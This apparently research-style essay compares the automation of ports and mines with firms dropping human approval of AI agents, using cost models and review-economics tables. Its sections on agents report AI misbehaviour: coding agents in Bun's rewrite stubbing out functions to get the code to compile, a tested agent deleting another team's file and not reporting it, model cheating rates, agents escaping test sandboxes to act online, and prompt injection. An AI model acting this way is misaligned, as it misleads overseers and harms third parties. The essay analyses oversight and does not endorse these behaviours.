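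Handling is also a tiny part of the cost of most goods. In Brooks's example, a 10 per cent cut in the cost of transporting a bottle of wine from Australia to New York would save one cent, which wouldn't change how much wine New Yorkers drink or where it comes from.

A manned terminal's cost disadvantage is also limited. Labour makes up about 33 per cent of the average cost of a container terminal in Antwerp, Hamburg and Bremerhaven, according to research that Harbi cites. If a rival halved its labour costs by automating and got the equipment for free, its total costs would fall by about 17 per cent. The equipment is expensive, so the actual gap is smaller, and the manned terminal is sometimes cheaper.

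Cargo sometimes moves to automated terminals, as it did in Los Angeles and Long Beach, although the Long Beach terminal's better site may also have attracted cargo. Switching is easiest within a port, where a shipping line can change terminals without changing its route. Before two highly automated terminals opened on Maasvlakte 2, The Loadstar reported a forecast that up to 1,000 jobs elsewhere in Rotterdam could be at risk if shipping lines moved to the new terminals. Fear of these job losses contributed to the 2016 strike and the job guarantee that followed.

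### Rotterdam and Antwerp

If automated ports take business from manned ones, Antwerp should have lost business to Rotterdam. The two ports are about 100 kilometres apart, compete for much of the same cargo and have similar labour costs, according to Harbi. By 2021, fully automated terminals had about 83 per cent of Rotterdam's deep-sea container capacity, while manned terminals had about 83 per cent of Antwerp's and one semi-automated terminal had the rest.

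| Period | Rotterdam, million TEU | Antwerp, million TEU | Antwerp as a share of Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.28 | 4.08 | 65% |
| 2021 | 15.30 | 12.02 | 79% |
| 2021, with Zeebrugge | 15.30 | 14.1 | 92% |
| 2024, with Zeebrugge | 13.82 | 13.53 | 98% |
| January–September 2026, with Zeebrugge | 10.75 | 10.4 | 97% |

Antwerp merged with the port of Zeebrugge in 2022, so the last three rows count both. The 2024 totals come from PortEconomics' *Antwerp-Bruges temporarily surpasses Rotterdam in Q1 2025*, which also reports that Antwerp-Bruges handled slightly more containers than Rotterdam in early 2025. Rotterdam had led Europe since 1966. The 2026 figures come from El Estrecho Digital's *El puerto de Róterdam pierde un 20 % del tráfico de transbordo* and *El puerto de Amberes-Brujas recupera el tráfico de contenedores* (both 2026).

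Antwerp therefore gained on Rotterdam for more than two decades while most of its terminals stayed manned. The growth may have had causes other than keeping operators. Since 2005 Antwerp has added a large new dock and deepened its approach from the sea, and it lies 80 kilometres inland, closer to many customers. The shipping line MSC also has a reason to keep sending ships there because it owns a stake in the port's largest terminal. Higher traffic doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, since Rotterdam's terminals may earn more on each container. The comparison shows only that a port could stay mostly manned while competing with an automated rival and not lose its cargo.

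The Port of Antwerp-Bruges did lose market share in the first half of 2025, when its share of traffic at ports from Le Havre to Hamburg fell by 0.7 percentage points to 29.8 per cent. It blamed a lack of terminal capacity, which is a different problem from losing customers because it's too expensive.

It is less clear why Antwerp kept its operators. Harbi found that neither labour costs nor any of the other usual economic factors could fully explain the difference. One likely reason is that Rotterdam had built up experience with automation since 1993, while Antwerp had invested in skilled dockworkers and advertised rates of 40 crane moves an hour. Belgian law also allows only recognised dockworkers to handle cargo. Rotterdam's Maasvlakte 2 was empty land, while Antwerp has little room to expand and would mostly have to convert working terminals. DP World, which has stakes in terminals at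 both ports, chose full automation in Rotterdam and semi-automation in Antwerp. These explanations remain tentative because Harbi conducted few interviews and most terminal companies refused to give figures.

Antwerp is now following Rotterdam towards automation. Automated stacking cranes have begun to arrive at Europa Terminal, where they will stack containers six high instead of three and raise yard capacity by up to 40 per cent, according to El Estrecho Digital's *The Europa terminal of PSA in Antwerp receives five record sized cranes* (2026). PSA plans to install 40. The terminal's new quay cranes still have operator cabs, and even with Europa's yard automated, terminals with about 70 per cent of Antwerp's present capacity would remain manned. The pressure to automate may be real but slow to take effect, and in Antwerp it seems to come more from a shortage of space than from cheaper rivals.

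### Why mines followed one another

An iron-ore mine sells at a price set by the world market, so a rival with driverless trucks makes more profit on each tonne but doesn't directly take the mine's customers. Higher costs threaten a mine's survival mainly when the price falls close to what it costs to produce the ore.

Ore quality can affect a mine's earnings more than automation does. If ore with 62 per cent iron sells for $70 a tonne and buyers pay in proportion to the iron, one extra percentage point of iron adds about $1.13 a tonne. That is roughly twice the 50 to 62 cents a tonne that GlobalData expected automation to save in the Pilbara. A mine with slightly richer ore could therefore keep all its drivers and still earn more than an automated competitor.

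Fortescue and BHP got driverless trucks in the Pilbara about five years after Rio Tinto's first trials there. Competitive pressure may explain this, but all three companies also faced the same wages, distances and shortage of drivers, so each could have reached the same decision without worrying about the others. Watching a neighbour succeed also makes an expensive project less risky, which could speed up adoption even if nobody is losing money by waiting.

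The Pilbara companies also compete for workers and investors. A company that needs fewer drivers can grow faster during a boom, and shareholders can compare costs per tonne across companies. Both pressures could lead a company to automate even if it isn't losing customers. The available evidence isn't enough to tell whether these pressures led the companies to automate or whether, more simply, similar companies made similar calculations.

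### Widely, and soon?

A prediction that ports would soon operate without people would have been wrong for three decades. But slow adoption can speed up, as it has in mining. China's count of autonomous haul trucks, which includes some that may still have drivers, rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and July 2026.

Slow adoption also barely weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they expect people to lose influence through many small steps, which is compatible with 30 years of gradual automation. Gwern doesn't give a date either.

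Port politics present a stronger challenge to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect firms to use their growing economic power to win over governments. American dockworkers persuaded Congress to restrict grants for automated equipment, and Belgian law still protects dockworkers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these workers had influence because ports still needed them. The Pilbara supports that reply, since unions there had lost most of their power before the driverless trucks arrived and did little to slow them. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether, when firms begin to remove human approval, the people who want to keep it can still stop the work.

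### What this means for AI agents

Firms can drop human approval even when doing so makes their results worse. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use AI agents either to make better decisions or to make decisions of similar or lower quality with far less cost and effort. Many container terminals seem to have automated for the second reason.

Suppose a firm's AI agent takes 100,000 actions a year, and human reviewers who cost $60 an hour spend three minutes approving or rejecting each one. They stop one mistake in every 1,000 actions, and each mistake would have cost the firm $2,000. Dropping approval saves $300,000 a year in labor and causes $200,000 in damage, so the firm gains $100,000 a year even though more actions go wrong.

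The firm would keep the reviewer if each mistake cost it more than $3,000, so its decision depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for. If each mistake did $5,000 of damage but customers bore $3,000 of it, the firm would still stop requiring human approval, even though the total damage of $500,000 would exceed the saving. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would reverse the decision.

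A firm may prefer an autonomous AI system to a supervised one that performs equally well, because human reviewers cost money, fall ill, go on strike or don't want to work at night. Supporters of proposals such as Scientist AI and Acemoglu's AI advisers therefore need to show more than equal performance.

Firms might be more likely to keep human supervision if it cost less. In the same example, with the firm bearing $2,000 per mistake, suppose it could identify the riskiest tenth of the actions and catch 80 of the 100 mistakes by reviewing only those.

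| What a person approves | Cost of approval | Cost of extra mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| No actions | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The riskiest tenth | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

Approving only the riskiest tenth of actions is by far the cheapest option. It resembles how a mine controller leaves most of the driving to the trucks and steps in when one needs help. This result assumes the firm can tell in advance which actions are risky. Shahidi and colleagues consider this a central problem in designing agents, which have to learn when to act and when to defer to a person. RAND modeled a world of purely assistive AI tools and a world of fully autonomous agents as boundary cases, and many firms may end up somewhere in between.

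The ports also give some encouragement to people who want to keep human approval. If rivals aren't forcing a firm to remove approval, a contract or law that requires it needn't put the firm out of business. Rotterdam's terminal companies each have their own union agreements, which are still changing, according to Marketplace's *A Dutch port demonstrates how automation in the industry could work*. Antwerp's experience suggests that a region can keep people doing the work for decades while its neighbour removes them.

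How strict a law can be depends on the industry. A rule that adds 17 per cent to a terminal's costs might be tolerable if customers can't easily leave, but ruinous if they can quickly move their business abroad.

### Questions to ask about an industry

Someone who wants to predict whether firms in a particular industry will drop human approval could start with these:

- How easily can customers switch, and how much of what they pay goes on approval? A shipping line may have its own money in a terminal, and handling adds very little to the price of a bottle of wine.
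- Does a delay make the result worthless, or can the firm solve the problem by hiring more reviewers?
- How expensive are the mistakes that approval prevents, and does the firm or somebody else pay for them?
- What would the firm lose during the switch? For a working terminal this can mean years of reduced capacity. A firm that is starting from nothing avoids most of that, which is one reason that so many automated terminals are on new land.
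- Can anyone refuse? Unions, regulators, insurers and customers might all be able to, but a veto is worth less if the work can move somewhere it doesn't apply.
- Is the alternative getting cheaper? Chinese mines had little reason to replace drivers at Australian equipment prices.

High-frequency trading differs from container shipping in nearly every respect. Rival firms chase the same trade, a slow decision is worthless, and a firm can change its software without keeping ships waiting. Gwern argues that no firm in that business could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable, which made it hard for anyone to step in when the trading firm Knight Capital's software began losing money. The forecast that competition will force firms to drop human approval is probably right for industries like trading, but the case for it is much weaker in industries that resemble ports.

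### The trouble with two chosen cases

Mines and ports are well-known examples of automation because they removed operators, and cases chosen for their outcome are poor evidence of how often that outcome occurs, or why. Other industries may have faced high wages, strikes and dangerous work and still kept their workers, in which case those pressures explain less than they seem to. Mines and ports may also be the wrong kind of case to compare with AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to inferring from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Evidence from cranes and trucks is open to the same objection.

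This criticism is right that we can't use two industries to estimate what share of firms will let AI agents work without approval. The figure of nine per cent of terminals shouldn't be used as a forecast for law firms or banks.

But a single counterexample can refute a general rule, even if it is atypical and however it was chosen. APM Terminals' choice in Rotterdam counts against the claim that firms remove people only when machines perform better, and Antwerp counts against the claim that firms which keep people soon lose to those that don't.

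Many firms in both industries also kept their operators, or gave up automation after trying it. Most terminals stayed manned, Auckland abandoned its project, and Whitehaven put drivers back in its trucks at Maules Creek. Comparing these firms with the ones that automated avoids part of the selection problem, because both had access to the same technology. A count of surviving terminals misses any that closed after losing to an automated rival. Port-wide traffic figures are less prone to this error, since Antwerp's total would have fallen if its manned terminals had been losing cargo to Rotterdam.

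The forecasters' own examples, high-frequency trading and computer chess, have the same weakness, since they are famous because people became a hindrance in them. A better test would list industries where firms could have removed human approval, without knowing in advance which ones did, and then count how many removed it and how long they took.

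## Where the comparison with software agents fails

Most of the differences between haul trucks and AI agents make firms more likely to remove human approval than mines and ports were to remove operators. Agents need very little capital, and waiting for a reviewer slows them down far more than a driver slows a truck. Two differences make firms less likely to do so: agents behave less consistently than machines on a fixed route, and they work on open networks instead of on fenced sites.

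The person working with a software agent also has a different job from a driver, because they supervise the agent rather than operate it. Mines and ports kept their supervisors when they removed operators, so their experience is poor evidence of what happens when a firm removes the supervisor too.

### Capital and copying

Firms have less reason to wait before deploying an AI agent because deployment costs so little. Long Beach Container Terminal cost $1.4 billion, and PSA's rebuild of Europa Terminal in Antwerp should take ten years. A firm can start using an AI agent in a day and can stop requiring human approval by changing a setting. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, requires its user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. The capital cost in the break-even condition is then almost zero, so even a small labour saving can justify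 removing the operator.

AI use is also cheap compared with wages. In 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub used agents to rewrite the software behind its Copilot assistant in the programming language Rust. The project took about 14.5 weeks, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove most of the work, put the cost at about $120,000 of AI use plus three weeks of his time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. A team of six engineers at $300,000 a year each would have cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million over that time, or 13 to 26 times as much.

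Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, also moved to Rust in 2026. According to Bun's account of the project, the AI cost about $165,000 over 11 days, compared with three engineers working for a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives an example of such work done by hand. About ten engineers at the software company Sentry spent a year and a half converting a smaller program in 2021.

| Project | Lines of code | Estimated cost | Cost per line |
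|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, by hand | 95,000 | $2–4 million | $21–42 |
| GitHub, with agents | 800,000 | $120,000 | $0.15 |
| Bun, with agents | 535,000 | $165,000 | $0.31 |

The gap in cost per line is smaller than the table shows. The two AI bills exclude the time of the people involved, including the teammates who reviewed the work at GitHub. GitHub's figure counts lines in the new program, while Bun's counts lines in the old one. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, the agents would still be 7 to 28 times cheaper per line.

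Neither rewrite clearly saved any wages. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, writes that his team would never have done the work by hand and would realistically have kept fixing the old program's bugs instead. Toub (2026) likewise writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents. Cheap agents can therefore lead a firm to do more work instead of employing fewer people, and someone has to review the extra work.

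A software firm can also easily reverse a decision to stop requiring human approval of agents' work. Auckland's port spent years on automation before abandoning it, whereas a software firm can restore approval the next day. That makes removing approval less risky to try, and so more likely, but also less permanent. Restoring it gets harder if the people who used to review the work have left or no longer understand it.

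Copies of a software agent share its mistakes as well as its skills. Bun's project ran about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at once. When Sumner told them to get the program to compile (turn into something a computer can run), they started replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He changed one instruction, and the problem stopped within hours. Sixty-four human drivers at a mine are unlikely to all pick up the same bad habit on the same day, though the mine also couldn't retrain them that quickly.

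### Speed and the review bottleneck

A driverless truck moves at about the same speed as one with a driver, and most of its advantage comes from working 10 to 12 per cent more hours. Drivers never had to stop the truck to check each turn, whereas a person who checks an AI agent's work can be much slower than the agent. Removing that person can therefore raise output far more than removing a driver does.

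Suppose an agent finishes a task in 20 minutes and a person then needs 60 minutes to review it. The effect of dropping review depends on how the firm has organised the work.

| Arrangement | Time per finished task | Tasks in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits while one person reviews | 80 minutes | 6 |
| The agent starts the next task while one person reviews | 60 minutes | 8 |
| The agent works non-stop and three people review | 20 minutes | 24 |
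| Nobody reviews | 20 minutes | 24 |

Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to finish a task and a person takes an hour to review it. Dropping review quadruples output if the agent has to wait for each review before starting the next task, and triples it if the agent keeps working but one person reviews everything. If the firm already employs three reviewers for the agent, dropping review delivers each task an hour sooner but doesn't raise output.

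But three reviewers cost far more than the agent. An engineer paid $300,000 a year for about 2,000 hours costs $150 an hour, so three reviewers working eight hours each cost $3,600 a day. Bun's $165,000 paid for 64 agents over 11 days, or about $10 per agent-hour. An agent working eight hours therefore costs $80 a day, and reviewing everything makes each task 46 times as expensive.

The extra output is partly a labour saving, as it was with driverless trucks, because the firm could get it by hiring reviewers instead. But a mine could recover its lost hours with about half an extra driver per truck, while this firm would need three full-time engineers per agent. Few firms would hire that many, so in practice most of the gain from dropping review would be extra output.

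An hour of human time per change is realistic for some firms. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that at Google, getting an average change through review takes about 60 minutes of its author's time. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the reviewer's time and an agent could take over some of the author's part.

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. If a careful reader covers 300 lines an hour, reading it all would take about 2,700 hours and cost $400,000, more than three times the AI bill.

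Open-source projects are also short of reviewers. Programmers submit changes to these projects as "pull requests", which someone can review before merging them into the main code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) concludes that human attention is becoming the scarce resource as agents submit more code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

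*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that firms can't keep requiring human review of agent-written code for long. According to the paper, mandatory review gives only an appearance of assurance and delays delivery, and for routine changes its drawbacks already outweigh its benefits.

So far, the trend in public code has been partly the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get any review, but the share without review fell steadily over the period it studied. Projects also merged agents' changes faster than people's in every month. Some of the added review may come from other AI systems, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing. The trend could be different in companies' private code.

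Firms can have people review only some of the changes agents make. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 agent-written pull requests and found that 28.3 per cent merged instantly, while others took up a lot of maintainers' time. Its model predicted which would be demanding from simple features such as file types and the size of the change. Reviewing the 20 per cent it ranked highest would have caught 69 per cent of the demanding ones. A demanding change isn't necessarily dangerous, but the result shows that software can help decide which changes people should review.

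In the 20-minute example, reviewing only a fifth of tasks would remove the bottleneck. The agent finishes three tasks an hour, so a reviewer would have an average of 100 minutes for each task reviewed. The firm would get all the extra output and pay one reviewer instead of three.

### When is review worth keeping?

When a mine removes the driver who operates a truck, a controller still watches the truck. The person working with an AI agent is often already its supervisor, so if a firm removes the person who approves the agent's actions, there may be nobody left to watch it. The closest equivalent in mining would be removing the controllers, which the big mining companies haven't done.

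Controllers also don't approve every movement, so one person can look after about 25 trucks. If they had to approve every turn, the mine would gain little from removing its drivers. This suggests that firms will fairly readily stop approving each action, but may keep people watching for trouble for much longer.

A firm that wants to minimise its costs should keep review for an action while

p × C > r + d

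where p is the chance that review catches an error that would otherwise go through, C is what that error would cost the firm, r is the cost of the review, and d is the cost of the delay. The values below are assumptions.

| Action | p | C | p × C | r + d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a help page | 1% | $200 | $2 | $10 | Drop review |
| Routine code change | 2% | $3,000 | $60 | $150 | Drop review |
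| Change to a payment system | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $150 | Keep review |
| Trade at a price that won't last | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | $505 | Drop review |

Nearly all of the $505 for the trade is the cost of delay, so a firm could justify reviewing it only if the review were almost instantaneous.

The chance p is different from the agent's error rate. If an agent is wrong one time in ten but a tired reviewer approves everything, p is zero and review is useless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of requests for permission. That could mean most requests are harmless, or that users have stopped reading them. The programmer Simon Willison thinks "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them behave safely.

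Automatic checks also reduce p, because they leave fewer errors for a person to find. Two AI reviewers checked every line of Bun's new code. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. The code then had to pass a test suite with about a million checks. Sumner read the agents' output for problems, but corrected the process instead of fixing the code by hand. The rewrite caused 19 known regressions, and his team has fixed them all.

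AI reviewers may not be good enough everywhere. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45 per cent of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68 per cent of those reviewed only by people. The paper treats this as evidence that human involvement improves results, but maintainers may leave AI to review the changes they care least about, and a merged change can still contain errors. The quality of the AI's comments is a more direct sign of weakness. In most of the AI-reviewed requests that failed, no more than 30 per cent of the AI's comments counted as useful.

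*Not All Agents Are Equal* found that in popular projects, agents' pull requests contained signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's did. This gives some support to the case for less human review, but it doesn't show that review is unnecessary, because people had chosen the agents' tasks and reviewed much of their code.

The rule is hardest to apply to rare disasters. If review has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a $100 million loss, it's worth $1,000 per action. But a firm has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 actions without that disaster. After that, a manager could easily conclude that a $150 review is a waste of money.

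The rule also leaves out some purposes of code review. *Beyond Code Generation* lists teaching colleagues about the code, keeping the design consistent and making someone accountable. A mine doesn't lose anything like this when it removes a driver. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can meet review's other goals too, but if a firm later wants people who understand its software again, agents can't provide them.

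### Are agents as steady as trucks?

Mines and ports removed operators partly because machines worked more consistently than people. AI agents are often inconsistent, which is a reason to keep people working alongside them. An agent can answer a question correctly and then fail on a slightly different version of it, whereas an unmanned crane repeats a small number of movements and its faults tend to be visible.

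*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models could answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. The weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

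These numbers don't measure how often agents fail at work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, which makes the models look worse. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which matter less for writing code. On the other hand, each question needed only one answer, while an agent's job can take dozens of steps. If an agent gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and never notices its errors, it has a 54 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without an error.

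Unlike haul trucks, software agents also sometimes cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says a model cheats when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The institute used another AI system to search records of models' reasoning and actions for cheating. That system can miss cases, so the institute treats its results as minimum estimates.

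The security company Gray Swan publishes rates for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives agents 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

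The table below shows how much these rates affect the value of review, assuming a reviewer catches half of the cheating and each case would cost the firm $5,000. The rates for Claude and Grok also come from Gray Swan, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating | Value of reviewing one task |
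|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | $28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | $103 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | $200 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | $465 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | $1,273 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | $1,570 |

If a review costs $150 and cheating is the only concern, the firm should keep reviews for the last four models and could drop them for the first three. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to detect cheating, so the rates in everyday work could be quite different. Still, the rates vary so much between models that two firms doing the same work could reach opposite decisions about review because they use different models.

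Cheating is also harder to catch than an ordinary fault. A stuck crane is obvious, but an agent that has bypassed a task may report that it finished. A reviewer who checks only the result can miss this. Reading the whole record makes it more likely that a reviewer will catch the cheating, but takes longer and costs more.

Like automated port equipment, agents don't fall ill, change shifts or go on strike. But a firm that relies on one AI company is exposed to that company's outages, much as driverless trucks depend on a single network.

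### No fence around the work

Mines and automated terminals are closed sites, whereas an agent that browses the web or reads email processes material that anyone could have written. People outside the firm can deceive an agent on an open network, and the agent can also harm them. Both risks are reasons to keep human approval.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A person reviewing the agent's actions might notice something odd. Claude Code now has an "auto mode" that automates many of these approvals. Willison considers it better than constant requests for permission, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases.

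In several tests in 2026, agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and acted on real outside systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. These tests were designed to observe agents' behaviour, and an ordinary firm may have weaker barriers.

A firm can fence in a software agent by limiting which files, accounts and websites it can reach, but this makes the agent less useful because much office work consists of dealing with outsiders. An agent that handles customer complaints has to contact customers, whereas a haul truck can do its job without leaving the pit.

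People can undo many of a software agent's actions, a protection that mines lack because nobody can undo a collision. A programmer, for example, can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents using its models and classed only 0.8 per cent of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible.

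If a firm could identify that 0.8 per cent in advance, it could keep approval for those actions alone. A person would then approve 800 of the 100,000 actions a year in the earlier example, at a cost of $2,400 instead of $300,000. This wouldn't prevent all the damage, since a wrong price on a website can lose money before anyone corrects it. But it suggests that open networks are a reason to keep approval for some actions, and only a weak reason to keep it for all.

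### Bargaining power in office work

Office workers generally have less power than dockworkers to stop firms from removing human approval. Employers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach said that a strike by a few hundred watchmen would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the cargo. Few programmers belong to a union that could shut down their employer. Many programmers are well paid, and some of that pay is probably economic rent, meaning more than it would take to keep them in the job, which gives firms a reason to automate. Unlike the American dockworkers, most programmers have no contract that lets them block new technology or claim the maintenance work that comes with it.

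Presidente's model of wage bargaining also implies that workers would have less bargaining power, because a firm that rents AI by the task has little money tied up in equipment that a stoppage would leave idle. People who understand an old and complicated program may be an exception, because the firm can't easily replace what they know.

Reviewers may not want to keep approving an agent's actions. Drivers didn't choose to be taken out of their trucks, but many programmers decide for themselves whether an agent needs permission for each action. They can drop a tedious part of their job and keep the rest, at least for a while. Human approval might therefore disappear from a firm without any manager deciding to remove it.

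Human approval is harder to remove where the law requires a qualified person to sign, as in parts of medicine, auditing and engineering. Like the lashers in Rotterdam, those professionals are a small group whose work the rest of the process can't do without. But a signature requirement doesn't guarantee careful review, because a doctor who has to approve 200 AI-written reports a day can comply with the law without reading them closely.

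### One system, many jobs

A driverless truck can't load a ship, so ports gained little from progress in mines. A general AI agent can write code, answer customers and prepare accounts, so an improvement in one model can affect many jobs at once. Adoption could therefore spread between industries faster than it did with mining and port machines, each of which needed years of trials.

Because AI is general, it can also take over the supervisor's work. A haul truck can't do its controller's job, but one copy of a model can review what another has written, as happened at Bun. Software work can therefore still be checked without human approval. But the reviewer may miss the same errors as the author, especially if both are copies of the same model.

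However, general agents take longer to trust. A mine can test a truck on the same few roads until it knows how often things go wrong. A firm that gives an agent a new kind of task every week has little basis for estimating p or C. Adoption has been uneven. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of its agents' actions in early 2026, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Programmers may have gone first because they can test the results automatically, and other fields may find review harder to give up.

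### How much autonomy users already grant

Many users already let agents work without approving each action. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in more than 40 per cent.

The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed, which is close to what a mine controller does. Anthropic's own staff stepped in less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

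Across Anthropic's wider business, 73 per cent of agents' actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for the most complex ones. If people kept approval mainly where mistakes do the most damage, one might expect the share to rise with complexity. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. In terms of the rule, the effort of review seems to have mattered more than the damage from errors.

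The longest 0.1 per cent of turns (uninterrupted stretches of work) also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of it. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

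This evidence has several weaknesses. It comes from one company, which sells the agents and used its own model to classify the data. Experienced users may always have been more willing to take risks. Agents have also improved a lot since February 2026, so the figures are probably higher now. And a user's choice isn't the same as a firm's policy, because a programmer who lets an agent edit files freely may still need a colleague to approve the finished change.

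Users still reject much of the code that agents write. *Beyond Code Generation* cites SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions in which users kept only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced and objected in 44 per cent of turns. Agents wrote virtually all of the code that users kept in 41 per cent of the sessions, and none of it in 23 per cent.

### What still carries over from mines and ports

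Firms will probably still remove people to cut labour costs even when results don't improve, as some container terminals did. Extra output will also remain worthless if the next step can't use it. A firm that produces four times as much code still has to decide which features its customers want. Much of the possible gain in the 20-minute example would disappear if the firm had only eight worthwhile tasks a day.

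Driverless trucks need good roads and a reliable network, and software agents need tests that show whether their work is right. Bun had a large test suite before its rewrite began, and because the tests were in a different language from the original code, they still worked on the new code. A firm with few tests would have to build them first, which could take far longer than switching on the agent. A firm starting a new project can arrange everything around the agents from the start, as port builders can on empty land.

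The people who remain after automation become harder to replace. Mining companies have struggled to recruit enough controllers, and software projects are short of people who can judge an agent's work. This shortage makes human review more expensive, which gives firms another reason to reduce it. It also gives the remaining reviewers some of the bargaining power that most office workers lack.
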